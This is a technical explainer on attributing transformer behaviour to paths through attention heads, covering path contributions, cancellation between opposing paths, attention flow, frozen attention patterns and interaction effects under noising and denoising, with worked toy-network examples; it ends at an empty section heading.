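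The same subtraction works in the small network. Giving A its clean value in the corrupted run moves the output to −1. Doing so with C held at zero moves the output to −4. The difference, +3, is the path sum for "A, then C" with any route in between. Holding B at zero instead moves the output to −3, so the part that goes through B is −1 − (−3) = +2. Blocking a head therefore gives a pathway effect without requiring a list of paths, though in a nonlinear network the result depends on the state of everything else during the two runs.

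### From fixed weights to derivatives

In a trained transformer, how strongly one head responds to another depends on the input, so the links do not have fixed weights like those in the example. A link's weight at a particular input is a derivative, the rate at which the receiver's output changes as the message on that link changes. Multiplying the derivatives along a path gives the path's local effect.

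A derivative at a single point can be misleading if the task effect covers a large change. Suppose the output is $A^2$, where $A$ equals the input, and the input goes from 0 (corrupted) to 1 (clean). The output rises by 1, but the derivative is 0 at the corrupted input and 2 at the clean one. The average derivative between them is 1, which gives the correct change.

Liu and colleagues' Complete Path Contribution uses this averaging for every path. It moves the input in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to the input of interest $x$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1:

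$$x(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x')$$

For a path that visits nodes $n_1, n_2, \ldots, n_k$ between the input and the output $y$, the contribution is

$$C_p = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial y}{\partial n_k}\,\frac{\partial n_k}{\partial n_{k-1}} \cdots \frac{\partial n_2}{\partial n_1}\,\frac{\partial n_1}{\partial x}\,(x - x')\, d\alpha$$

Each derivative measures only the direct effect of one node on the next. When the nodes are vectors, as head outputs are, each derivative is a matrix and the product is a matrix product. In the small linear network the derivatives are constant, so the formula gives the five effects in the table.

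Completeness, the property that all the path effects sum to the task effect, follows in three steps:

$$y(x) - y(x') = \int_0^1 \frac{dy}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha = \int_0^1 \sum_p \big(\text{product of derivatives along } p\big)\, d\alpha = \sum_p C_p$$

The total change in the output is the integral of its rate of change along the line. By the chain rule, that rate is a sum of products, one for each path, and each product includes the factor $(x - x')$. The integral of this sum is the sum of the integrals, so the total change is the sum of one integral per path. The network doesn't have to be linear, but it must be differentiable along the line.

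A computer approximates the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, so the contributions only approximately add up to the change in output. Liu and colleagues report this error for ViT-B/16, a transformer that classifies images. For one class, the sum of the contributions differed from the true change by 1.8% with 128 steps, 0.9% with 256 and 0.2% with 512.

The baseline determines which change in output the contributions add up to. They sum to the task effect if the baseline is the corrupted prompt, and to the difference between the outputs on the prompt and the blank input if the baseline is a blank input. These can be quite different, so saying that contributions sum to "the output difference" is informative only if the baseline is known.

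The line between two prompts also passes through inputs that no one could type, since there is usually no word halfway between the vectors for "John" and "Carol". Patching uses only values from real prompts, but it can combine them in ways that no real prompt would, so neither method keeps the network in states it would reach by itself. Liu and colleagues argue that the many small changes in their method are less likely than one large replacement to push the network outside its normal range.

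### The earlier work on influence paths

Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) had already defined a single path's contribution in *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*. They used the same chain rule as Liu and colleagues to expand an input's influence into a sum over paths. They required the path influences to add up to the input's influence, which they called conservation. Liu and colleagues describe their own path score as mathematically equivalent to this earlier one.

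The earlier work studied LSTMs, a type of language network that came before transformers. The task was to choose the right verb form after a singular or plural subject, as in "the boys run". The output measure was the logit difference, which is the score of the correct verb form minus that of the incorrect one. The baseline was a vector midway between the singular and plural forms of the noun, so the path scores measured only the effect of grammatical number.

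Lu and colleagues also found effects of opposite sign on similar paths. When a noun of the other number stood between the subject and the verb, it pushed the output in the opposite direction along its own equivalent path, without weakening the subject's main path. The model chose the wrong verb when this noun's effect was larger than the subject's.

Their later BERT paper moved from paths to pathways. BERT is a transformer that fills in missing words, and it is too large for listing every path to be practical. The paper scores a pattern by an average product of derivatives, without the factor for the change in the input, so the score is a slope: the change in the output per unit change in the input. To get a share of the task effect, one has to multiply each term by the difference between the clean and corrupted inputs before summing.

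### Adding paths without listing them

The distributive law makes a sum over thousands of paths quick to compute. A path through named heads consists of stretches from one head to the next, and any route for one stretch can combine with any route for the others. The sum over all combinations therefore equals the product of the sums for the stretches. Lu and colleagues prove this for patterns. The pattern's influence is the average product of the derivatives of each named node with respect to the one before it, where each derivative includes every route between the two.

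For "A, then C" in the small network, the stretches are:

$$\underbrace{1}_{\text{input to A}} \times \underbrace{(1 + 2)}_{\text{A to C, directly or through B}} \times \underbrace{1}_{\text{C to output}} = 3$$

The calculation gives the path sum of +3 without treating the two paths separately. Replacing the factor of 3 with the direct link's weight of 1 excludes the route through B.

Software can do the same thing in a transformer with a backward pass, the standard procedure for computing derivatives from the output back to the input. For example, a pathway might run through heads 3.0, 8.6 and 9.9 of GPT-2 small, with any MLPs but no other heads in between. The backward pass starts at the output and keeps only the derivative that arrives at 9.9, with the other heads blocked. It carries that derivative back through 9.9, keeps what arrives at 8.6, carries that back to 3.0, and finally carries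 it back to the input. One backward pass per integration step covers all 4,096 choices of MLPs. The result does not show how the effect divides among those paths, but many claims about pathways do not depend on that.

Liu and colleagues apply this idea to any subnetwork. They mark which nodes and links a path may use, set the derivatives on all others to zero, and define the subnetwork's contribution as the sum over the remaining paths:

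$$C(H) = \sum_{p \in P(H)} C_p$$

Here $P(H)$ is the set of paths whose nodes and links all belong to the subnetwork $H$. A head's score is the sum of the effects of all paths through it, and a link's score is defined the same way. For input units and single neurons, these sums match the older measures Integrated Gradients and neuron conductance, respectively.

Completeness then holds at every level. If several groups of paths together contain every path in $H$ exactly once, their contributions sum to $C(H)$, since adding the groups adds the same path contributions in a different order. In a transformer, the heads in one layer don't meet this condition, because a signal can bypass them through the residual stream. Adding the scores of heads in different layers doesn't give a valid total either, because a path through two heads would count twice.

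To divide the paths of ViT-B/16 properly, Liu and colleagues counted the skip connection, which copies a position's vector past a layer's attention heads, as one more option in each layer. With two chosen layers of 12 heads, a path has 13 options at each, which gives 169 groups: 144 with a head in both layers, 24 with a head in only one, and one with no head in either. Leaving out skip connections can leave out most of the signal. They made up 75.4% of the nodes in the BERT patterns that Lu and colleagues extracted.

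### Comparing the sum with a joint patch

Path contributions add up by construction, so this is no evidence that their sum matches the effect of corrupting a pathway. Liu and colleagues tested whether it does in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They took one neuron in the first hidden layer, with 16,384 paths through the next two layers to a given output. They patched all its positive paths together, then all its negative paths together, and then all its paths.

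They repeated this for each of the 100 combinations of a true digit and an output digit. In all three cases, the effect of patching was close to the sum of the contributions, so the path sum was a good substitute for the joint effect for this neuron.

The result is encouraging, but it covers only one neuron in a digit classifier with no attention heads. In an attention head, queries multiply keys, and the resulting weights multiply values. The sum of path effects may therefore predict joint patching less well for a pathway through several heads than it does in the digit classifier. Running the joint patch on that pathway would test this directly.

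### Why shared links cause no double counting

Many paths in a pathway share links, so summing their effects can look like double counting. *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) considers two ways to add up attention weights across layers, which treat shared links differently.

Abnar and Zuidema's first method, attention rollout, treats each attention weight as the proportion of information that passes between two positions. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products over all paths, which amounts to multiplying the layers' attention matrices. To represent the residual stream, it first averages each matrix with one in which every position attends only to itself. Their second method, attention flow, treats each weight as a capacity and finds the largest total flow that fits through the network. A path can carry no more than its smallest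 link capacity. They point out that the capacities of separate paths cannot simply be added, because two paths that share a link might together exceed that link's capacity.

Signed effects do not compete for capacity in this way, because when A sends a signal to B and C, both receive all of it. Oskin (2026) argues in *Through the Looking Glass* that shared links need no special treatment when contributions are signed and locally linear, because the contributions of different paths add. A shared link appears as a factor in several products, just as $a$ appears twice in $ab + ac = a(b + c)$. In the small network, the link from B to C carries +2 for one path and −3 for another, and both should be counted because both effects reach the output.

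The link sum counts paths repeatedly for a different reason. For each link on the route, it adds the total score of all paths through that link, so a path that uses several of those links is counted several times. The path sum adds the effect of each path only once.

Maximum-flow methods also cannot represent negative effects, because a capacity cannot be less than zero. *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) uses the size of the attention weights, their gradients, or the product of the two as capacities. The versions with gradients set every negative value to zero before averaging over the heads. This may discard a lot, since Oskin found that across 18 language models, the contributions pushing away from the predicted token had a median size of seven times the net contribution, although Oskin measured individual components, not paths.

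As Oskin notes, maximum flow measures how much could be routed through a network, not how much arrives. Treating the small network's weights as capacities and setting its two negative links to zero gives a maximum flow of 10, but the true task effect is 5. Using absolute values instead gives 11. The path through A, B and C delivers an effect of 2, even though its narrowest link has a capacity of 1.

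The flow along a particular route may not have a single value. With the negative links removed, one unit of flow from A can go directly to C and then to the output, go through B before C, or split between these two routes in any proportion. The total flow is the maximum of 10 in every case, so the flow along A → B → C can be anything from 0 to 1. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht found that such ties are common in practice. They add a penalty term that picks out one solution, but this does not restore the negative effects.

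Attention flow can still serve its original purpose of ranking input words. Abnar and Zuidema tested it on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They compared each method's scores with the effect of blanking out each word. At the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw attention weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But they averaged the heads in each layer before applying either rollout or flow, so the scores describe routes between word positions and do not show which heads carried the signal.

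Overlap does cause errors when someone counts components instead of adding effects. Oskin traced predictions back through the components that drive them and found that many components share sources. Multiplying the number of components at the first step by the number of sources each uses overstated the true count after two steps by a median factor of 3.6.

### What frozen attention patterns leave out

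Some methods, such as attribution graphs, simplify path sums by freezing each head's attention weights at their values from one run. If the normalisation steps are also fixed, every path that uses only heads has a constant weight, as in the small network, so its effect can be computed without an integral.

The drawback of freezing attention weights is that a path through a query or a key then has no effect. In the earlier example, a Name Mover put weight 0.8 on "Mary" and 0.2 on "John", and corrupting both its query and the value it reads from "Mary" lowered its contribution by 3.3. With the weights frozen from the clean run, the value path gets +2.4 and the query path gets 0, leaving 0.9 of the drop unexplained. With the weights frozen from the corrupted run, the value path gets +1.5. In both cases, the path effects sum exactly to the change in the simplified model with frozen weights, but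 not to the task effect.

Path Contribution lets the attention weights change. If the weights and the value both move steadily from their corrupted to their clean levels, it assigns 1.95 to the value path and 1.35 to the query path, for a total of 3.3.

Frozen attention patterns also make it hard to tell which heads carried a signal. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain this problem for attribution graphs, whose nodes are features (recognisable patterns in a model's activations). Each link between two features is a sum over different sequences of heads. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the number of layers between the features, so separating out each sequence's contribution takes a lot of computation. A claim about an ordered pathway needs one of those contributions, so the sum is not enough even if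 it is correct.

A model's answer can depend on which heads carry a signal. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Kamath and colleagues found that one group of heads carried the signal from "banana" when the colour was right, and another group did when it was wrong. The colour in the question affected the queries of both groups and so determined which group attended to "banana". Changing the colour features in the queries was enough to flip the answer from yes to no.

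To recover this information, Kamath and colleagues break down the attention score, the number that a head computes for each pair of positions before the softmax. If the residual stream is a sum of features $f_i$ at the query position and a sum of features $g_j$ at the key position, the score is

$$s = \sum_{i,j} f_i^\top W_{QK}\, g_j$$

where $W_{QK}$ is a matrix that combines the head's query and key weights, and the sums include terms for biases and for whatever the features fail to capture. Each term is the effect of one pair of features, and the terms add up to the score. They do not add up to the attention weight, because the softmax also compares the scores of all the other positions. A head may attend to "Mary" because "Mary" has a high score or because "John" has a low one.

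They also measure how much each head contributes to a link. To do this, they represent the residual stream as features at every layer, so a signal can pass through at most one head between two successive sets of features. The part of a link that goes through attention is then a sum with one term per head. But unlike in the earlier graphs, links through MLPs are not linear in these graphs, so their scores may hold only for the prompt that produced them.

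## Why can a pathway have a different sign or rank from the heads on it?

A head usually lies on many paths, and patching it changes all of them, so the head's effect is the net effect of those paths. In the small linear network from the previous section, the path through A, B and C contributes +2 to a task effect of 5, but none of the three heads has a positive effect.

### Head effects in the small linear network

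The network was

$$A = x, \qquad B = 2A - 3x, \qquad C = A + B, \qquad y = 9x - 4A + C$$

with $x = 1$ on the clean prompt and $x = 0$ on the corrupted one. All three heads output zero on the corrupted prompt, so noising a head here means setting its output to zero. The effects below are relative to the clean output of 5.

| Corrupted head | Heads that change as a result | New output | Head effect | Effects of the paths through the head |
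|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B becomes −3, C becomes −3 | 6 | −1 | −4 + 1 + 2 |
| B | C becomes 1 | 6 | −1 | +2 − 3 |
| C | None | 5 | 0 | +1 + 2 − 3 |

Each head's effect equals the sum of the effects of all paths through it. This holds in any linear network, by the same distributive law that made path sums quick to compute. The routes into the head and the routes out of it each have a sum, and multiplying the two gives one term per path:

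$$E(h) = \Big(\sum \text{routes from input to } h\Big) \times \Big(\sum \text{routes from } h \text{ to output}\Big) = \sum_{p \text{ through } h} E(p)$$

The signals entering a head can cancel, and so can its effects along different routes to the final output. C receives signals of +1, +2 and −3, so its output is zero on both prompts and patching it has no effect. A's output changes between the prompts, but its routes to the final output have weights of −4, +1 and +2, which mostly cancel. A researcher who looked only for heads with different activations on the two prompts would find A but miss C.

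Liu and colleagues measure cancellation by adding up the sizes of the path effects, ignoring their signs, and dividing by the size of the net effect. The ratio is 7 for A, 5 for B, and has no finite value for C. A ratio of 1 means all paths through the head have the same sign, so no path can have a larger effect than the head. The path through A, B and C has an effect of +2, which is larger in size than A's effect of −1, so some other paths through A must have negative effects.

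### Ranking routes by their heads

A researcher might try to rank routes by adding up the effects of the heads on them. For the four routes that use at least one head, this gives a very different order from the path effects:

| Route from input to output | Sum of head effects | Rank | Path effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | −2 | 4 | +2 | 1 |
| A → C | −1 | 1 (tied) | +1 | 2 |
| B → C | −1 | 1 (tied) | −3 | 3 |
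| A | −1 | 1 (tied) | −4 | 4 |

The most helpful route has the lowest sum of head effects. Ignoring the signs does not fix the ranking, because A → B → C then comes first by head effects (2) but third by path effects, behind A alone (4) and B → C (3).

No formula that uses only the head effects can give the correct path effect for every route. The routes A → C and B → C have identical head effects, −1 for the first head and 0 for the second, so any such formula must give them the same score, even though their path effects are +1 and −3.

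The path through all three heads can also have different effects in networks with the same head effects. The next table compares the original network with two others that have the same heads but different link weights.

| | Original network | Second network | Third network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input → output | +9 | +7 | +5 |
| Input → A → output | −4 | −2 | 0 |
| Input → A → C → output | +1 | +1 | +1 |
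| Input → A → B → C → output | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Input → B → C → output | −3 | −1 | +1 |
| Task effect | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Effects of A, B and C | −1, −1, 0 | −1, −1, 0 | −1, −1, 0 |

Patching single heads gives identical results in all three networks, even though the path through A, B and C supports the task in the first, has no effect in the second and works against the task in the third. There are five unknown path effects but only four measurements (the three head effects and the task effect). The gap is far larger in a real transformer such as GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and trillions of paths. To learn the sign of a pathway's effect, a researcher has to measure the pathway itself.

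### Cancellation in trained vision models

Liu and colleagues measured how much paths cancel in trained vision models, using the path contributions defined in the previous section. Their main example is the digit-classifier neuron with 16,384 onward paths to each output. On images of a 3, this neuron was active but barely changed the score for "3".

For the score of "3", the positive and negative contributions of the individual paths almost cancelled. These contributions were about as large as in cases where the neuron had a large net effect, such as raising the score for "9" or lowering the score for "8".

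They had picked this neuron because it was often active and contributed substantially to the correct digit's score overall, but its contribution did not closely follow its activity. One neuron chosen this way is little evidence of how common cancellation is, so they examined all 128 neurons in the same layer, for every combination of a true digit and an output digit. In 12,400 cases the neuron made a nonzero contribution, which they split first among the neuron's 128 links to the next layer, then among its 16,384 paths to the output.

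The cancellation ratio was roughly three times as high for paths as for links, and its distribution was nearly the same in three networks trained from different random starting points. Some increase was expected, because splitting a link into paths can reveal opposing effects but never remove them. An increase this large, however, means that even link scores hid most of the opposing effects in this network. Some neurons had small net effects because their paths were weak rather than because the effects cancelled.

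The comparison input, or baseline, can also reverse a path's sign. Liu and colleagues repeated the measurement with black, grey, white and average images as baselines. Almost every path kept its sign on most images, but on a few images almost every path changed sign, because the neuron's activation was higher on the image than on one baseline and lower than on another. In a language model, a path could likewise change sign if one corrupted prompt weakens a head's signal and another strengthens it.

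Their evidence for attention heads comes from ViT-B/16, the image classifier described earlier. On the 50 validation images of pill bottles, they measured the paths through pairs of heads in two chosen layers. Paths through a head in both layers contributed little on net compared with paths that used a head in one layer and skipped the heads in the other. In one pair of layers, they checked three more image classes and found that the head-to-head total was small because positive and negative contributions of similar size cancelled.

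The head-to-head contributions also varied between images of the same class. Liu and colleagues summarised this variation as a few patterns, each a set of head pairs with positive and negative weights. The patterns changed sign from image to image, so an average over the class can poorly describe what a pair of heads does on a single image. However, because the patterns are added to an average, a sign change in a pattern does not mean that every head pair in it switches from helping to hindering.

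The same kind of cancellation appeared in a third vision model, a small network trained to predict the responses of cells in a mouse's retina. Its strongest negative paths ran through the same second-layer units as its strongest positive ones, so neither was visible in a unit's net score. Of the three models, only ViT-B/16 has attention heads and none processes language, so the ratios may not carry over to a model like GPT-2 small.

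### Heads that lower the right answer's score

Language models do contain heads with large effects of opposite sign. The clearest examples in the IOI circuit are the Negative Name Movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10, which attend to "Mary" and then lower its logit. Wang and colleagues tested what these heads would write if they attended only to a given name. With the sign of the output reversed, the name was among the five highest-scoring tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head, so these heads do roughly what the Name Movers do, but with the opposite sign. Wang and colleagues speculate that this makes the model less confident, which limits its training loss when it is wrong.

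A path through a Negative Name Mover can support the task. If an earlier head makes head 10.7 attend less to "Mary", 10.7 lowers the logit of "Mary" by less. The path from the earlier head through 10.7 then has a positive effect, even though 10.7 itself has a negative one. A head that increases the attention of both the Name Movers and the Negative Name Movers to "Mary" supports the task through the Name Movers and opposes it through the Negative Name Movers. Patching the whole head shows only the net effect.

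An explanation can leave out opposing heads without fitting the model's score any worse. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit that excluded the Negative Name Movers (two heads with large effects), the Backup Name Movers and a few other heads. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, while that of their complete 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. A close match to the model's total score is therefore weak evidence that an explanation gets the signs of the individual effects right.

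*Don't Think of the White Bear* (2025), a study of what happens when a model is told to avoid a word, found a similar mixture in a larger model, Llama 3 8B Instruct. It tested how each of the model's more than 1,000 heads affected production of the forbidden word. Most heads had almost no effect, but a few raised or lowered the word's score by up to 4 logits. The paper suggests that a small number of specialised components interact to produce the behaviour. Single-head effects cannot show whether those heads signal to one another, or which routes the opposing effects take.

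### Direct and total effects

A head's direct effect is the part of its effect that reaches the logits without passing through any later head or MLP. Its total effect also includes every route through later components. In the small network, A has a direct effect of −4 and a total effect of −1, because its routes through B and C add 3. B has no direct effect, but its total effect is also −1.

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, compared the two in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 heads per layer. The model answered multiple-choice questions with the letter A, B, C or D. For each head and MLP, they computed how much its output directly raised the correct letter's logit relative to the average logit of the four letters. Averaged over 128 questions, 45 components (32 heads and 13 MLPs) accounted for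 80% of the total positive direct effect.

They then patched each of the 45 components and let the change propagate through the rest of the model. The total effects were only loosely related to the direct effects. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, while head 18 of layer 24 had a modest direct effect but a very large total effect. This head moves information about the right answer to the final position, where later heads use it in their queries to find the matching letter. Because it works mostly through other heads, a ranking by direct effect would understate its importance.

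Lieberum and colleagues could not fully explain the drop for the top two components. They suggest that later parts of the model may weaken logits that are too strong, but they did not test this. They also note that patching mixes activations from two prompts, and that they held the final normalisation fixed when computing direct effects. In addition, the direct effect is a component's contribution on one prompt, while the total effect is the change when its activation is replaced with one from another prompt. Some of the gap could therefore have causes other than opposing paths.

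*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) found a similar gap in Alibaba's Qwen-2.5-72B when the model wrote the wrong sign in a maths answer. The study ranked heads by how strongly they directly favoured the wrong sign. The top head, in layer 77, added 0.36 logits to the wrong sign's lead. On 147 other errors, where the lead averaged 5.19 logits, removing the head's output reduced the lead by only 0.17 logits and corrected none of the answers. The opposite happened in one of Google's Gemma models, where some late heads had no direct effect on the sign, but removing them still changed the lead because later MLPs used their output.

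These gaps can also cause errors in fast methods that estimate effects from derivatives. *AtP* (2024), a paper on one such method, examined neurons whose importance the method had badly underestimated. In two of the worst cases, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times the total effect, so routes through later components must have cancelled most of it. Among all components with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77. Strong cancellation between direct and indirect routes was therefore uncommon in these data, but it did occur in some important neurons.

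### Heads that help in one setting and interfere in another

In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) sort heads by whether they help or hinder a task. They multiply each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They adjust the gates, but not the model's weights, so that the model predicts the correct text as well as possible.

A gate near 1 could mean that the head helps, or that the head makes no difference and nothing pushed the gate down. To separate these cases, Nam and colleagues fit the gates once with a slight pressure toward 1 and once with a slight pressure toward 0:

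- Facilitating heads keep a high gate both times, because removing them hurts performance.
- Interfering heads keep a low gate both times, because removing them helps.
- Irrelevant heads follow the pressure, ending near 1 in one fit and near 0 in the other.

The method was applied to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on syntax, common-sense and maths tasks. When individual heads were switched on and off, performance changed as expected from their labels. About 26% of heads were facilitating on the syntax tasks, compared with 53% on maths.

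The labels were much less stable when Nam and colleagues repeated the fit with ten random starting points. On the syntax tasks, 68.5% of the heads in the 8-billion-parameter model were facilitating in at least one run, but only 1.4% were facilitating in every run. Similarly, 59.2% were interfering in at least one run, but none were interfering in every run. The two larger shares add up to 127.7%, so at least 27.7% of the heads received both labels. The labels were more consistent on maths, where 18% to 38% of heads were facilitating in every run, depending on the model.

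Nam and colleagues conclude that a head's role depends on which other heads are active. The small linear network has the same property:

| Heads switched off | Output of C on the clean prompt | Effect of C |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | +1 |
| A | −3 | −3 |

C appears irrelevant when A and B are both active, but it helps when B is off and interferes when A is off. Switching off a head removes every path through it, and C's effect is the sum of its remaining paths. A head can therefore change from helping to interfering without any nonlinearity. In a trained transformer, nonlinear interactions can also change the effects of the remaining paths (see the next section). The gate results do not separate these two causes, and some of the instability may come from the fitting procedure finding different solutions.

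### What sums over positions and prompts can hide

A head acts at every token position, and researchers usually test it on many prompts. Positive and negative effects can also cancel when researchers combine the results into one score.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with three links at two token positions. The last column is added here for comparison.

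| Link | Score at position 1 | Score at position 2 | Sum | Sum ignoring signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | −100 | 0 | 200 |
| Second | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Third | −10 | 12 | 2 | 22 |

The first link has by far the strongest effects but the lowest sum. Ignoring the signs also swaps the other two links, so the whole ranking reverses.

Haklay and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by scoring the links of GPT-2 small on the IOI task, using derivatives to estimate the effect of patching each link. They made one ranking by adding the absolute values of the scores. For the other, they added the signed scores over positions within each prompt and then took the absolute value. The two rankings disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of links. Rankings made with the same method on different subsets of the data disagreed on only 3.9%, so cancellation between positions changed which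 links looked most important much more than normal variation between samples did.

Adding scores over positions can also rank a link with small effects at many positions above a link with one large effect. In a second example from Haklay and colleagues, one link scores 2 at the first position and 0 at the second, while another scores 1.5 at both. The second link has the higher sum, 3 against 2, although the first has the largest single score. On the IOI task, rankings by total size and by largest single-position score differed on 17.5% of the top 1% of links.

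The signed sum correctly measures what a link contributes overall. If a link adds 100 at one position and subtracts 100 at another, corrupting it at both positions in a linear network leaves the output unchanged. But a pathway usually uses a head at a particular position, such as a Duplicate Token head at the second "John", and the signed sum may have a different sign from the effect there.

Effects can also cancel when averaged over prompts, which can change how pathways rank. Suppose pathway P has an effect of +3 on half the prompts and −3 on the rest, while pathway Q has an effect of +1 on all of them. Q has the higher average effect, 1 against 0, but P has the larger average size (ignoring sign), 3 against 1. The signed average measures how much a pathway contributes to the average task effect, while the average size measures how strongly it acts on a typical prompt. Random variation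 also increases the average size, and the sizes for different pathways do not add up to the task effect.

Chinchilla has components that behave somewhat like P. Lieberum and colleagues found that most of the 13 MLPs they studied strongly raised the right letter's logit when the answer was one of one or two particular letters. For other answers, these MLPs had little effect or made the right letter less likely. Such an MLP has a positive effect when averaged over all questions, but separating the questions by correct answer shows where its effect is small or negative.

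Averaging also affects the cancellation that Liu and colleagues measured in the digit classifier. They averaged each path over the images of a digit before sorting the paths into positive and negative. A path that helped on half the images and hurt equally on the rest would average to zero and add nothing to either side. Their ratios therefore include cancellation between different paths, but not within one path across images.

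Haklay and colleagues address the problem by scoring links separately at each position. To compare prompts of different lengths, they divide each prompt into labelled spans, such as the subject of a sentence, and match spans with the same role. On a task where GPT-2 small completes a range of years, such as "from the year 1741 to the year 17", position-specific circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as circuits that ignored position, but used far fewer links. That task needed no spans because all its prompts had the same length. When the method uses spans, it still adds signed scores within each span and averages them over prompts, so opposing effects can cancel.

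## What happens to path effects when paths interact?

In the small linear network of the earlier sections, a path had the same effect whatever the other paths carried. Real transformers multiply some signals together and respond to others only up to a limit, so corrupting one path can change the effect of another. Noising and denoising the same path can then give different effects, and the effects of individual paths need not sum to the task effect under either method.

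### Paths that overlap and paths that need each other

Suppose two paths, p and q, each carry 0 on the corrupted prompt and 1 on the clean prompt. If either path is enough to produce the output $Y$, then $Y = \min(1, p + q)$. If both are necessary, then $Y = pq$.

| Paths carrying the clean signal | Output if either is enough | Output if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| p only | 1 | 0 |
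| q only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The task effect is 1 in both networks. When either path is enough to produce the output, noising p has an effect of 0, because q still produces it, and denoising p has an effect of 1. When both paths are necessary, noising p has an effect of 1 and denoising p has an effect of 0. The effects for q are the same, so the two path effects sum to 0 or 2, not to the task effect of 1.

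The interaction effect is the difference between the two measurements:

$$I(p) = \underbrace{[Y(1,1) - Y(0,1)]}_{\text{noising } p} - \underbrace{[Y(1,0) - Y(0,0)]}_{\text{denoising } p}$$

The interaction is −1 when either path alone is enough and +1 when both are necessary. Path p adds less when q is clean if the interaction is negative, and more if it is positive.

### Dividing the interaction between the paths

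The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. For a path p, it is the average change in the output when p switches from corrupted to clean, taken over every possible order of switching the paths one at a time. With two paths whose combined effect is 1, if either path is enough to produce the full effect, p adds 1 when it switches first and 0 when it switches second. If both paths are necessary, these contributions are reversed, so p's Shapley value is one half in both cases.

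The path contribution that Liu and colleagues compute by integrating derivatives is also one half. Let both signals rise together from 0 to 1, so that $p = q = \alpha$. For $\min(1, p+q)$, the derivative with respect to p is 1 until $\alpha$ reaches one half and 0 afterwards. For $pq$, the derivative is $q = \alpha$. The two integrals are

$$\int_0^{1/2} 1 \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \int_0^1 \alpha \, d\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

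Both methods give effects that sum to 1, so they satisfy completeness. However, a score of one half does not show whether p is redundant or essential, while the results of noising and denoising together do.

The two methods agree here because both treat p and q alike and both make the scores sum to 1. They can disagree in other networks, such as $Y = pq^2$. Its table of outputs is the same as for $pq$, so the Shapley values are still one half each, but the integrated contributions are one third for p and two thirds for q. The Shapley value uses only outputs where each signal is either fully clean or fully corrupted, while the integral also depends on the outputs in between. Liu and colleagues note that the two methods always agree in a multilinear network, where the output is a sum of products and each path's signal appears at most once in any product.

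Their own example of such a network computes $a + b - ab$. Each input has a direct path to the output and a path through the product. Raising both inputs from their baseline of 0 to 1 increases the output by 1. Each direct path has an effect of 1 by every method. Each path through the product has an effect of −1 under noising, 0 under denoising and −1/2 by either the Shapley value or the integral. The four noising effects sum to 0 because they count the product twice, and the four denoising effects sum to 2 because they leave it out.

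An exact Shapley value requires the path's effect under every combination of the other paths. With 20 paths, that is 524,288 combinations. The integral takes much less computation. Liu and colleagues checked how well it represents the range of patching effects in their digit classifier. They patched each of the 100 strongest paths through one neuron under 3,001 conditions, in which different sets of other neurons in that neuron's layer had baseline values. For these paths, the integrated contribution was close to the noising effect, and the gap was much smaller than many of the differences across conditions. So any single score left out a lot of variation, even where the methods agreed.

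### The interaction inside a noising effect

Vaidvanathan and colleagues apply the same analysis to whole heads. The head $h$ takes the place of p, and everything that bypasses it takes the place of q. The bypass consists of the residual stream and the other heads in the same layer. In their terms, denoising measures the pure indirect effect and noising measures the natural indirect effect:

$$\text{noising effect} = \text{pure indirect effect} + \text{interaction}$$

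with the interaction equal to

$$Y(\text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted, } h \text{ clean}) - Y(\text{clean, } h \text{ corrupted}) + Y(\text{corrupted})$$

An experimenter who has noised and denoised a head already has all four outputs. The terms can be confusing, though, because Judea Pearl's original definition of the natural indirect effect corresponds to denoising.

The task effect is the sum of three parts: the pure indirect effect, the pure direct effect (the effect of making everything except the head clean), and the interaction. These are 1, 1 and −1 when either path is enough, and 0, 0 and 1 when both are necessary. In the second case, the whole task effect is interaction, so it can't be attributed to either path alone.

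The size of the interaction depends on how far the change of prompt moves the head's output ($\delta_h$), how far it moves the bypass ($\delta_B$), and how sharply the rest of the network curves between those values. For a smooth network, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

$$\text{interaction} = \delta_h^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

where $\bar{H}$ is the average matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the residual stream. The interaction is zero if the head or its bypass has the same value on both prompts. It is also zero if the later layers simply add the two changes together, as any linear network does.

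Attention breaks this condition even within a single head. In the earlier Name Mover example, noising the query has an effect of 1.8, but denoising it while the value is still corrupted has an effect of only 0.9, because the head scales what it copies by how strongly it attends.

Artificial test models can lack these interactions. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 transformers whose weights a compiler had set to run known programs. Researchers use such models to test circuit-finding methods because they already know the correct circuits. In 99 of the models, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and input tested. A method could therefore work well on these models but poorly on a trained one.

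### How interactions change the ranking of heads

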